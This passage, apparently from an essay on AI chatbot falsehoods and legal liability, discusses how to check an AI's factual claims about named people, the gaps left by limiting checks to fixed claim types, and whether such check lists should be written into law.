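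Finding a page about the fine doesn't confirm the claim either, because a different Henrike Toldam may have paid it. The strict check therefore requires a match on something besides the name, such as her employer or town.

**Errors of other types.** Any list of types will leave something out; a list of dates and figures, for example, would miss the invented meanings in Jung and Gonen's test. In Reason, Volokh considers extending his model to false medical information, such as a made-up quotation from a reputable medical source. He mentions an American case in which the court rejected a claim against the publisher of an encyclopedia of mushrooms that allegedly contained misleading information on how to identify the deadliest species. A check limited to numbers, dates and named people would miss a claim such as "This mushroom is safe to eat".

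A company could guard against this by checking a small random sample of the claims that its list leaves out. If a new type of claim turned out to cause enough harm, the company would add it to the list under the decision rule. It could also remove a type that models had learned to get right.

A list of claims to check would be harder to revise if a legislature had written it into law. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that rules for a particular technology can lock in early designs and favour large companies, and that general legal principles can deal with AI better. A law that required checks on dates because GPT-4o got them wrong in the 2026 FactNet test could outlast the problem. But general principles mostly take effect when someone sues, and a planning official in a small town may not be able to afford to sue, even if she finds out what a chatbot told her neighbours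 about her.
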